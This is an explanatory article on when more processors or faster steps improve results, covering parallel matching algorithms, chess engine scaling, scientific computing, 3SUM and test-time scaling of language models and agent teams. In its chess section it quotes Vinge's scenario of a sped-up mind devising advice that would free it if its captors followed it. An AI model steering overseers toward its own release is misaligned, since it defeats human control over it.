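
The parallel method avoids building up an assignment and does algebra instead. Suppose two workers can each do both of two jobs. Write a row for each worker, with a 1 for each job they can do, and calculate the determinant:

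1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0

Each product represents one complete assignment, but the minus sign makes the two cancel out. If random numbers replace the 1s, for example 3 and 8 in the first row and 5 and 2 in the second, they almost certainly won't cancel:

3 × 2 − 8 × 5 = −34

If no complete assignment exists, every product contains a zero, so the determinant is zero whatever the random numbers are. So a nonzero result proves that everyone can get a job. Since determinants are in NC, this gives a fast parallel test, known since 1979. But unlucky random numbers can make the determinant zero even when a complete assignment exists, and theorists wanted a method that always works.

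About a decade ago, three researchers found a method that didn't rely on luck, but it needed far too many processors. The number can grow like n to the power log n, which is about 10³⁰ for 1,000 workers. Chatterjee and colleagues need only a fixed power of n. They replace each 1 with a carefully chosen block of numbers from the theory of error-correcting codes, and add extra columns. For Ann, Ben and Cara, the resulting grid has 225 rows and 252 columns. They then test whether any row is a combination of the others, which is also in NC.

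A complete assignment is impossible exactly when some group of workers can do fewer jobs between them than the group has members. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the rows are independent unless such a group exists, so the test never gives a wrong answer. Their method can also find the assignment. Oded Goldreich notes in his comments on *Bipartite Matching is in NC* that the result applies only to matching between two separate groups, such as workers and jobs, and not to pairing within a single group.

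The method takes few steps but a huge number of operations. Kopparty and Saraf (2026), in *On the CGGRT Criterion for Detecting Bipartite Perfect Matchings in NC*, found a version with a smaller grid, but for n = 1,000 workers the grid still has roughly a billion rows and a billion columns. Filling it in takes roughly n⁶, or 10¹⁸, operations, whereas a classical step-by-step algorithm needs about n^2.5, or 30 million. The complexity theorist Eric Allender, replying to readers of Limaye and Husfeldt's article, said he didn't expect faster parallel programs in practice.

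The result shows that a problem isn't necessarily sequential just because every familiar method for it is. It is much weaker evidence against the existence of inherently serial problems, because nobody had shown that matching was P-complete, and the random method had given researchers reason for decades to think a reliable one might exist.

### When faster steps help more than extra processors

An algorithm's greatest possible speed-up from extra processors is its total work divided by its serial depth. P-complete problems can therefore still gain a lot from parallel processing. A circuit with 1,000 levels of 1,000 gates each can run up to 1,000 times faster on 1,000 processors. A circuit with the same million gates in 500,000 levels of two can run only twice as fast, and any further speed-up requires making each step faster.

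Adding processors helps most with large collections of separate cases, big sums and matrix multiplications, and searches in which each candidate can be tested on its own. It also helps with simulating a larger system, because each processor can compute one region. Simulating the same system further into the future mostly requires faster steps, unless an approximation can skip some of them.

Work on mathematical proofs benefits from both more processors and faster ones. Many processors can explore different approaches at once and check the steps of a written proof in parallel. But if an approach needs 50 lemmas, and each can be found only after the one before, finding them takes 50 rounds of work no matter how many processors are used.

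## What extra computing power has bought in chess, science and engineering

A faster machine may finish sooner without giving better answers. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge illustrated this by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

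Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which takes more than speed. He thought even the weak kind could be dangerous, because a prisoner whose captors thought a million times more slowly could spend years working out advice that would incidentally free the prisoner if the captors followed it.

Some methods give better answers with more time, even if nobody changes them. A chess program can use extra time to look further ahead and choose a stronger move, and people have used chess ratings to measure how much stronger. Vinge's question about a sped-up dog's mind rests on the assumption that speed makes each thought arrive earlier without improving it, though he added that the dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first.

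### Elo points per doubling

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which predict results. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half, is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

In the early 1980s Ken Thompson had his chess machine Belle, the reigning computer champion, play against itself. One copy looked one ply (a single move by one player) further ahead than the other. Each extra ply raised Belle's rating by an average of 246 points. If each extra ply took five or six times as much computation, the gain was about 100 points per doubling. Thompson found no sign that the gain shrank as the search got deeper.

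However, each of Thompson's matches had only 20 games. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reviewed seven such experiments and concluded that none had enough games to measure the gain reliably. By Heinz's formula, a score of 75% over 20 games is consistent with a true score from 56% to 94%, or a rating lead of about 40 to 480 points.

Heinz then ran seven matches of 1,050 to 3,000 games each with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program. This time the gain clearly shrank with depth. Later tests of two other programs, Gaviota and Stockfish, varied the number of positions searched or the thinking time instead of the depth, and showed the same pattern. Adam Hair posted the Gaviota results in the forum discussion *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time*, and the Stockfish results come from *Experiments*, a collection of computer chess tests.

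| Program | Advantage of the stronger copy | Gain with the least computation | Gain with the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz 6 | One more ply | 159 | 84 |
| Gaviota | Twice as many positions per move | 194 | 124 |
| Stockfish 9 | Twice as much time | 109 | 45 |

The last figure is uncertain because that match had only 100 games. Given the number of draws, the true gain could be from about 7 to 85 points.

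Other estimates also fell over the years. *The New Chess World Champion*, a blog post from about 2015, put the gain at 30 points per doubling, down from 50 a decade earlier. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a chess forum post, Blass (2026) put it at almost zero for today's best programs.

Draws explain part of the decline. Two very strong players usually draw, even if one of them is clearly better, and a draw pulls their ratings together. Hair recalculated the Gaviota gains without draws, and they fell only from 265 to 245 points. By the same calculation, the gains for Fritz 6 fell from 250 to 191 points, so the benefit of searching deeper did shrink in that program, though less than the usual ratings suggest.

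*Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, reports a test in which one copy of the chess program had eight times as long to think as the other. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost only 5, yet its rating lead was just 218 points, or about 73 per doubling of thinking time. In a companion test, the stronger copy had the normal time but ran eight parallel threads, and it led by 179 points. Parallel processing thus provided about four-fifths of the benefit of an eightfold increase in speed, because a chess program can explore many lines of play at once.

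### Old and new programs with equal time

Chess programs have also improved a great deal without faster hardware. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions of Stockfish at three fixed time limits. From version 9 (February 2018) to version 18 (January 2026), Stockfish gained 470 rating points in the shortest games and 268 in the longest.

Another way to measure such progress is to give the older program more time until the two are evenly matched. The Stockfish project did this with version 14, from 2021, and version 17, from 2024. When version 17 had ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, version 14 needed about six times as long to match it. When version 17 had six times as much time, the project estimated the factor at 16. It extrapolated that figure, because version 14 was still behind in the longest test, which gave it eight times as long as version 17. The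 factor probably rises in longer games because each doubling of time adds less strength, so the older program needs more doublings to catch up.

Three years of programming therefore improved Stockfish as much as a computer 6 to 16 times as fast would have. Hardware would have had to double in speed every 10 to 15 months to match that.

Chess programs have improved partly by ignoring more bad moves. Stockfish 10 has to examine about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a nominal depth of 49 plies. But a program that skips more moves can also miss more at a given depth, so version 17 isn't equivalent to version 10 on a computer 338 times as fast. In *Experiments*, the older program ProDeo scored 92% against Stockfish 8 when both searched to depth 4, but only 30% at depth 12.

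*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites a comparison over a longer period. It found that an ordinary home computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, could have played at his level if it had run a modern program.

The value of extra time also depends on how a player uses it. In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one commenter argued that people long remained better than programs at correspondence chess, in which players can spend days on a move. Human experts followed the few most important lines very deeply, while programs spread their effort over a huge number of positions. On this account, giving both sides more time helped the humans more, even though they thought more slowly. The commenter added that a home computer in the 1990s might have only 16 megabytes of memory, and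 that extra time helped a program less once that memory was full.

### Training against searching

A game-playing program that learns from experience can use more computing power to train for longer before it plays or to search more positions during the game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, compared these two uses in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself and a search improves on the network's choice of moves.

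Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from three by three to nine by nine. On each board, the best networks gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training computation, until they played perfectly. Hex has no draws, which may be one reason the gain didn't shrink sooner. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so a perfect nine-by-nine player needed about 120,000 times as much as a perfect three-by-three player.

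In the range where strength was still rising, a network with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of its games. Jones noticed that a very simple game has the same odds. Suppose each player draws one random number for every unit of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with k times as many draws as the opponent wins with probability:

k ÷ (k + 1)

A Hex program with k times its opponent's computing power wins k/(k+1) of their games, or two-thirds when k = 2. Its Elo lead is 400 × log₁₀(k), so each doubling adds 120 points and each tenfold increase adds 400. Perhaps more computing power in effect gives a program a larger pool of strategies, which is more likely to contain the best one, but Jones thought the match between this explanation and the results might be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann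 and Gros later found similar relationships in the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

Training and search could also replace each other. Each tenfold increase in training let a network reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search, until it was looking at only a single position. Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily, and suggested that this was because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them. But training happens only once, whereas a program has to search again at every move. More training therefore makes sense for a program that will play millions of games, and more search for one that faces a few important decisions. Developers of language models face a similar choice, which the next section covers.

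### Weather, proteins and oil

Thompson, Ge and Manso collected historical data on computing power and performance in chess, Go and three fields with more obvious practical value. For weather prediction, they used the error in temperature forecasts from the US weather agency NOAA. For protein folding, they used a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. For oil exploration, they used the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that found oil or gas. They removed a time trend from the oil data because companies drill the easiest sites first.

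| Field | Change with ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points higher | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points higher | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day weather forecasts | Error 0.33 °F smaller | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points higher | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 |

In each case the following formula fits the data, where a and b are constants for the field:

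performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

Each further improvement of the same size therefore requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. NOAA's average error for three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. If that trend continued, reducing the error by another degree would take about 1,000 times as much computing power, and by two degrees about a million times as much.

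The reason improvement takes so much more computing power differs from field to field. In chess, the number of positions multiplies with every ply. If each player always has ten possible moves, there are 10,000 sequences of four plies and a million sequences of six. In weather forecasting, a finer grid has many more points. Forecasters also run their models 50 to 100 times with slightly different starting conditions, because small errors in the initial measurements can grow into large ones. Many forecasters want a global model with a one-kilometre grid, which would need about 2,000 times as much computing power. By the formula, that would reduce the error by only about 1.1 °F, though a finer grid would also show mountain ranges and other features that an average temperature error doesn't capture.

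A small improvement in the score can still be valuable. An offshore well costs about $650 million on average, so an oil company can justify buying a very large computer if the computer prevents a few dry holes. Thompson and colleagues note that each of the oil companies they studied had a more powerful supercomputer than the one NOAA used to forecast the whole country's weather.

The data can't show how much of the improvement came from hardware alone, because programs, measurements and computers all improved over the same decades. A statistical fit can therefore attribute progress to computing power when it had other causes. In chess, the fit attributes all but 12% of the variation to computing power, although better versions of Stockfish gained hundreds of points with no increase in thinking time. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures include the algorithm changes needed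 to use more powerful computers, but they cite experiments as evidence that computing power itself causes improvement. For example, before NOAA asks for money to buy a faster computer, it lets a forecast that normally has to finish in one hour run for two, which shows what a computer twice as fast would achieve.

Some of the individual results are also weak. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable computing figures for only five systems, two of which were versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold. They had planned to study four oil companies but dropped two for lack of data and a third because its numbers looked implausible. The trend for BP can't continue for long, since a success rate can rise by 43 points at most twice without passing 100%.

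Falling prices long made this exponential growth affordable. If computing power stops getting cheaper, each step will cost many times more than the last. Thompson and colleagues expect that this would slow progress in many fields.

### Better algorithms

A better algorithm can save more time than any likely improvement in hardware. One example is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The obvious method checks every group of three, or about n³ ÷ 6 groups. For a million numbers, that is 1.7 × 10¹⁷ groups, which would take more than five years to check at a billion per second.

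The textbook method first sorts the list. Suppose it is −8, −3, 1, 2, 5, 6. Starting with −8, the program needs two other numbers that add up to 8. It tries the smallest and largest of the rest, −3 and 6, which make 3. That is too small, so it replaces −3 with the next number up, 1, which makes 7, and then with 2, which makes 8. If a sum were too large, it would replace the larger number with the next one down. Each move rules out a number, so the program needs at most n moves for each starting number, or about n² in total. A million numbers then take at most a trillion steps, or about 17 minutes at a billion steps per second. Even on a computer 1,000 times slower, the textbook method would finish in 12 days, long before the obvious method on the fast computer.

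This advantage grows with the length of the list. For a billion numbers, the obvious method takes about 170 million times as many steps as the textbook one.

But a new algorithm can also be a major theoretical advance and save almost nothing. For decades nobody could lower the exponent of 2, and many computer scientists adopted the hypothesis that nobody ever would. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted it with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered and that the two researchers then simplified and strengthened. Claude also checked the main results with the proof assistant Lean. The number of steps now grows as n^1.9992. Ignoring constant factors, the saving for a billion numbers is:

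n² ÷ n^1.9992 = (10⁹)^0.0008 ≈ 1.017

The new algorithm therefore takes about 1.6% fewer steps. At a billion steps per second, the textbook method would run for almost 32 years, and the new one would finish about six months earlier. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, before the new algorithm halved the number of steps. Extra work per step could easily cancel such a small saving, because each step of a complicated algorithm usually takes more work than comparing three numbers.

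The new method also speeds up work on other problems. It solves a version of a key problem about finding triangles in networks faster, and theorists had already shown that progress on that problem would make many others easier. These include finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent in the running time falls from 3 to 2.9995, and comparing tree-shaped data such as the folded structures of RNA. Later work may lower these exponents further, now that the supposed barrier is gone.

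### Operations per second as a measure of ability

For one program doing one task, instruction throughput can be a good guide to performance. If doubling a chess program's speed adds 70 points, we can predict roughly how well it will play on next year's computer, at least until the gains shrink. Throughput is much less useful for comparing different programs. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions per second and was about as strong as the world champion. According to the Stockfish team, version 18 searches more than 500 million per second on the most powerful hardware, only two and a half times as many, but it is stronger than any human even on old or cheap computers. In one speed test on a desktop processor, a 2023 version of Stockfish searched about 1.3 million positions per second, less than 1% of Deep Blue's rate.

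Throughput is no better for comparing different tasks. Ten times as much computing power added about 240 Elo points in chess and cut the error in weather forecasts by a third of a degree, but those gains have no common scale. Neither figure would help predict what the same increase would do for mathematical research or running a company.

Vinge's question therefore has no general answer. A chess program plays better with more time because stronger moves are among the possibilities it searches, and it can identify many of them by looking far enough ahead. A dog's mind would gain from a thousand years of thinking only if it could likewise come up with better ideas, tell them from worse ones and build on them; otherwise, greater speed would only bring it to the same conclusions sooner.

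## Whether longer or parallel reasoning gives better answers

A language model can use extra time to find better answers, either by writing one longer chain of reasoning or by making many separate attempts at a problem. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) calls these sequential and parallel test-time scaling, where "test time" is when people use a trained model. A faster chip helps with both, because the model can write a longer chain or make more attempts before a deadline. Extra chips mostly help with separate attempts.

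### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
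| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is ten times smaller, it needs about ten times as many attempts. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once a model has solved the easy problems in a set, each additional problem often takes exponentially more computation.

In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated attempts help on 115 tasks about formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In one task, the model must follow the rules of a simple imaginary machine that checks whether "abba" reads the same backwards, and report how many steps the machine takes. DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model from 2025, got 12.5% of the tasks right with one attempt at each. With 32 attempts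 at each, at least one was right for 39.1% of the tasks.

If every attempt had stood a 12.5% chance of success, 32 attempts per task would have solved 98.6% of the tasks. The chance must therefore have been close to zero for many tasks. Each doubling of attempts added about five percentage points to the share solved, and the researchers estimate that reaching 90% would take more than 10,000 attempts per task.

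### Picking out the right answer

The formula counts a problem as solved if at least one attempt is right, but that helps only if someone can tell which one is right. Choosing an attempt at random leaves the chance of success at p, however many attempts there are.

One solution is to take the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote is then right 65% of the time with three attempts and about 98% of the time with 101. If the model is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 35% and about 2%. On the formal-language tasks, a vote among 32 attempts got 17.4% right, slightly less than the 17.8% from two attempts with a perfect checker.

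Attempts by the same model also tend to contain the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to use a small trial to estimate how many AI agents in a group contribute independent evidence. In some groups that number reaches a limit, after which extra agents add no more independent evidence.

A good checker can matter more than extra attempts. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five inexpensive models 100 programming problems each. With one attempt per problem, the models solved 419 of the 500 cases. The models then wrote three programs for each problem, and at least one was right in 457 cases.

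| How the final program was chosen | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 419 |
| The same model judges three programs | 376 |
| The same, but keeping the first program if the judge picks none | 437 |
| The program that passes the most public example tests | 453 |

Tripling the number of programs at first made the results worse, mostly because the judging step often failed to return a choice. Running the example tests that came with each problem was more accurate and took less computation, since no model had to read the programs again. Mathematics problems had no such tests, and a model judge did only slightly better on them than a vote, with 186 correct answers against 182.

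### How much longer reasoning helps

In 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could do much better on hard problems by reasoning at length before answering. Researchers soon found a crude way to make other models reason longer. Whenever a model was about to end its reasoning, their software blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait". *Continually self-improving AI* reports that accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning forced this way, at least up to a point.

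Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite experiment, which shows what a model loses when it has to be brief. In *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they told Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to write only terse notes before answering.

| Test | Normal reasoning | Terse notes |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 91.4% with 299 tokens | 67.9% with 51 tokens |
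| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 72.8% with 569 tokens | 43.0% with 100 tokens |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 60.8% with 321 tokens | 41.0% with 46 tokens |
| Science questions (MMLU-Sci) | 62.1% with 453 tokens | 60.4% with 48 tokens |

The model answered the mathematics questions about five times faster with terse notes, but got many more of them wrong. Its score on the science questions fell by less than two points, perhaps because many of those questions test knowledge more than calculation.

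Current models reason at length by default. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a single answer to a mathematics problem could use up to 131,072 tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of 60 competition problems with one answer each, at an average cost of ten cents, so extra reasoning could do little to improve its score. More reasoning helps less reliably with agents, which use tools to work through a task. Yang and colleagues cite research by Kapoor and others in which a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and test.

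Progress can also stall in very long sessions. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents running on the model Qwen3.8-27B work on a machine-learning task. The agents' average score was 52.0 out of 100 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve.

### Longer against parallel at equal cost

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared parallel and sequential reasoning using the same number of tokens. Five models answered competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. In the parallel version, a model made three, six or nine separate attempts, and a vote among them decided the answer. In the sequential version, it made the same number of attempts one after another and could read and improve its earlier work each time.

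Sequential reasoning was more accurate than parallel reasoning in 43 of 45 comparisons, equally accurate in one and less accurate in one. The largest difference was on a 2025 mathematics competition, where the model Qwen3-235B got 76.7% right with six sequential attempts and 30.0% with six parallel ones.

However, each attempt could use only 4,096 tokens, which may be too few for a hard mathematics problem. A sequential model can continue an attempt that runs out of space before reaching an answer, whereas a parallel attempt that runs out is wasted. The experiment is therefore good evidence that six connected attempts beat six short separate ones, but weaker evidence that they would beat six separate attempts with enough room to finish. Yang and colleagues cite two other studies in which a single chain did worse than parallel attempts with the same budget once it passed a certain length.

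Parallel work also did better in two of the studies described above. In the machine-learning task, Wang and colleagues compared one agent working for 12 hours with two agents working for six hours and sharing notes. The pair raised the average score by 5.4 points, while the longer session raised it by 0.7. On the formal-language tasks, DeepSeek V3.1 got 13.9% right in its long-reasoning mode and 17.8% with two ordinary attempts and a perfect checker. Two attempts were therefore enough to match long reasoning in Dong and colleagues' own results, although they write that it takes at least four.

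Methods that use the same amount of computation can take different amounts of time. Sequential work often needs less computation to reach a good answer, but parallel work is often quicker. In image generation, *UniT* (2026) reports that a model that improved its picture step by step did as well with four images as with ten separate tries. The model had to make the four images one after another, but with enough chips it could make the ten separate ones at once.

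### When longer reasoning goes with failure

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) lists several studies in which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. One way this can happen is that a model changes a right answer into a wrong one. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the effect of revising answers, where p is the share that were right at first, r the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and d the share of right answers that it spoils:

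change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × d

Suppose that when a model revises its answers, it corrects 30% of the wrong ones and spoils 5% of the right ones. If half its answers were right at first, revision raises its accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. If 90% were right, revision lowers its accuracy by 1.5 points, because there are many more right answers to spoil.

The largest drop in performance in these tests came on everyday tasks in simulated apps, where an action can't always be undone. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 55 of 160 tasks when it stopped to review its work after every two steps, compared with 78 without these pauses.

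The formal-language study seems to be broader evidence against long reasoning. Ordinary programs solved each task in under a millisecond with perfect accuracy, while the models took between ten seconds and six minutes. Dong and colleagues report that the models were 10,000 to 350,000 times slower, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, got only 27.8% right. All the models dated from 2024 or 2025, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current ones.

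The researchers also compared how long each of ten models took with how well it did on five groups of tasks. Longer reasoning went with worse results in 46 of the 50 pairings of model and task group. They conclude that long reasoning is more often a sign of struggling than of success. Some models kept repeating the same failed steps.

But this pattern doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the failures, because hard problems take longer and are also more likely to go wrong. The study's own data fit this explanation. The researchers used the running time of an ordinary program as a measure of a task's difficulty, and in the three most complex groups of tasks, longer running times went with worse results in 28 of 30 cases. Testing whether long reasoning does harm requires varying its length on the same problem. The researchers did this with DeepSeek V3.1 and got mixed results. Long reasoning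 raised accuracy from 5.8% to 20.8% on the simplest group of languages and lowered it from 9.1% to 3.6% on one of the most complex.

A planning study shows how long reasoning can be both necessary and linked to failure. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro towers of labelled blocks to rearrange. In one of the simplest problems, the model had to put block 3 on top of block 16. Seven blocks lay on top of block 3 and three on top of block 16. Moving a block takes two steps, lifting it and putting it down, so the shortest plan has:

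2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 22 steps

When Gemini succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, or about 1,000 for this example. The researchers took this steady rate as evidence that the model works through the moves one by one. Summaries of its reasoning support this interpretation, since they show the model listing the blocks in each tower and then planning to remove them in order.

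The model used the most tokens on the longest problems, and it also failed most often on them. It apparently needed those tokens to solve the long problems at all, so comparing only token counts and success rates would make long reasoning look harmful when it was not.

### When more agents help

Agents can also divide a task among themselves or share what they learn. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups. They gave each set-up the same tools and total computing budget, so each member of a larger team had less computing to use.

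Teams of agents with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions. But all the teams did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning game in which every move depends on the ones before. Teams also tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Those tasks left less room for improvement, but the agents still had to use tokens on messages, and a message can't include all the information the sender has.

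These rules are rough. The researchers' statistical model explains a little over a third of the variation in performance, but it picked the best kind of team in 87% of the cases held back to test it. For agents that serve customers and other users, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that the burden of proof is on whoever proposes a team.

Teams did much better in experiments by Wang and colleagues, who chose 12 long tasks, from speeding up chip software to writing formal proofs. A program could score every attempt. With 100 agents, the researchers could run each one separately and keep the best result, put them all in one team, or form ten teams of ten and keep the best team's result. Team members had no manager and shared notes on a forum.

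Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 agents working separately on 10 of the 12 tasks. On one formal proof task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100, and the best separate agent scored 19.0. A single team of 100 lost to the ten small teams on all four tasks it attempted.

A simple calculation explains most of this. If scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how much they vary), the best of N attempts has an expected score of:

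μ + σ × a

The factor a is 1.54 for ten attempts, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. For large N it is close to √(2 ln N), which grows very slowly. On the machine-learning task, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. This gives:

Best of 100 agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 82

Best of 10 teams: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92

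Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds only about one standard deviation to the best result, while working together raised the average by more than two. One big team has a high average but gets only one attempt, and its members tend to copy one another. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying helps a small team but can leave a large one with a single idea.

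Kim and colleagues found that a central coordinator stopped many errors from spreading, but Wang and colleagues found that a coordinator made teams worse, because the other agents had to wait for it and could share discoveries only through it. The results may differ because the scoring program already caught bad solutions in Wang's tasks.

### Two computer-checked proofs

Agent teams have had their largest successes in formal mathematics, where a program called a proof assistant checks every step of a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians were expected to need years to turn it into a form that a computer could check.

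Anthropic did this in 11 days in August 2026 with dozens of Claude agents. The agents wrote 13 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean and about six billion tokens in all. A single agent writing 1,000 tokens per second without a break would have needed 69 days to write as many. People sometimes suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was one line stating the theorem.

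The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab. The lab describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026). An agent could use the tree to choose what to prove next. Because the platform stored statements separately from their proofs, one agent could use a statement while another was still proving it.

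If theorem B depends on theorem A, someone discovering both for the first time may have to find A before thinking of B. But Wiles's proof was already known, so the agents could write down many of the intermediate statements in advance and work on them at the same time, which removed much of the waiting. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, and the final proof uses 29,511. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three more weeks for one major part, and they finished that part the same evening.

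Researchers at Anthropic also tried the method on a much smaller scale. Agents on three personal Claude subscriptions, working together only through Prove2Me, produced a computer-checked proof of Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. This 1937 theorem states that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. The company thinks that, with the right software, people could check other major results using ordinary subscriptions.

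Checkable work suits parallel effort because a failed attempt wastes only computing time. If ten agents try to prove a theorem and one succeeds, the proof checker Lean can verify that proof, and the others can build on it without reading it. Without a checker, small chances of error would add up. If each of 29,511 theorems had a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be about 5%.

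Lean can't determine whether a statement is the one the agents need, or whether an unproven statement is true. So other agents usually checked each statement before any agent worked on it, and caught several false ones early.

Both projects checked known mathematics. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same work said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only what this kind of checking can now do. The speed of these projects is a poor guide to how fast a team could find a new proof, because nobody can list the intermediate steps of a new proof in advance.

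### Replacing written reasoning with fewer, wider steps

Some researchers are trying to shorten the chain of reasoning by having the model do more work in each step. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times over its internal numbers before it writes anything. Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, built one from a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Instead of writing out its reasoning, it updates 64 lists of numbers, all at once, and does this twice. It then writes its answer one token at a time as usual.

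On four programming tests, the looped model scored an average of 63.6%, compared with 63.2% for the same model trained to reason in writing. The reasoning phase was 42 times shorter, but the whole system produced output only 9.2% faster. Amdahl's law gives this result if reasoning had taken only about 9% of the total time.

The tests are weak evidence about hard problems, because a version trained to answer without any reasoning scored 62.7%. Written reasoning added only half a point, so the loops had little benefit to reproduce. Adding loops didn't help either, as the average score in a simpler version of the design was 63.2% with three loops and 61.7% with eight.

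Another method gives the model more to read, since it can read many tokens at once but must write them one by one. When Zhang and colleagues supplied notes on how to solve similar problems, the terse version of Qwen2.5-7B recovered most of its lost accuracy, rising from 67.9% to 89.3% on school mathematics and from 43.0% to 71.0% on competition problems. But the model also wrote longer answers again, so it was only 1.5 times as fast as with normal reasoning on the school problems and 1.1 times as fast on the competition problems, not counting the time needed to find the notes.

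### How much quality a doubling of computation buys

The table gives some of these results as the average gain per doubling of computation. The tests differ in difficulty, so the rows show only how widely that gain varies.

| Use of the extra computation | Model and test | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning, from 100 to 569 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, competition mathematics | 12 |
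| A second agent that shares notes | Qwen3.8-27B, machine-learning task | 5.4 |
| More attempts with a perfect checker, from 1 to 32 | DeepSeek V3.1, formal languages | 5 |
| More attempts with a vote, from 1 to 32 | DeepSeek V3.1, formal languages | 1 |
| Longer session, from 6 to 12 hours | Qwen3.8-27B, machine-learning task | 0.7 |

Speed gives better answers when a problem needs more steps than the model has had time to write, or when the model sometimes succeeds and a checker can recognise the success. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and there is time for ten attempts. A machine ten times as fast raises the chance of at least one success from about 10% to 63%. If there was already time for 1,000 attempts, the faster machine adds almost nothing. More attempts also don't help if the model cannot produce a correct answer.

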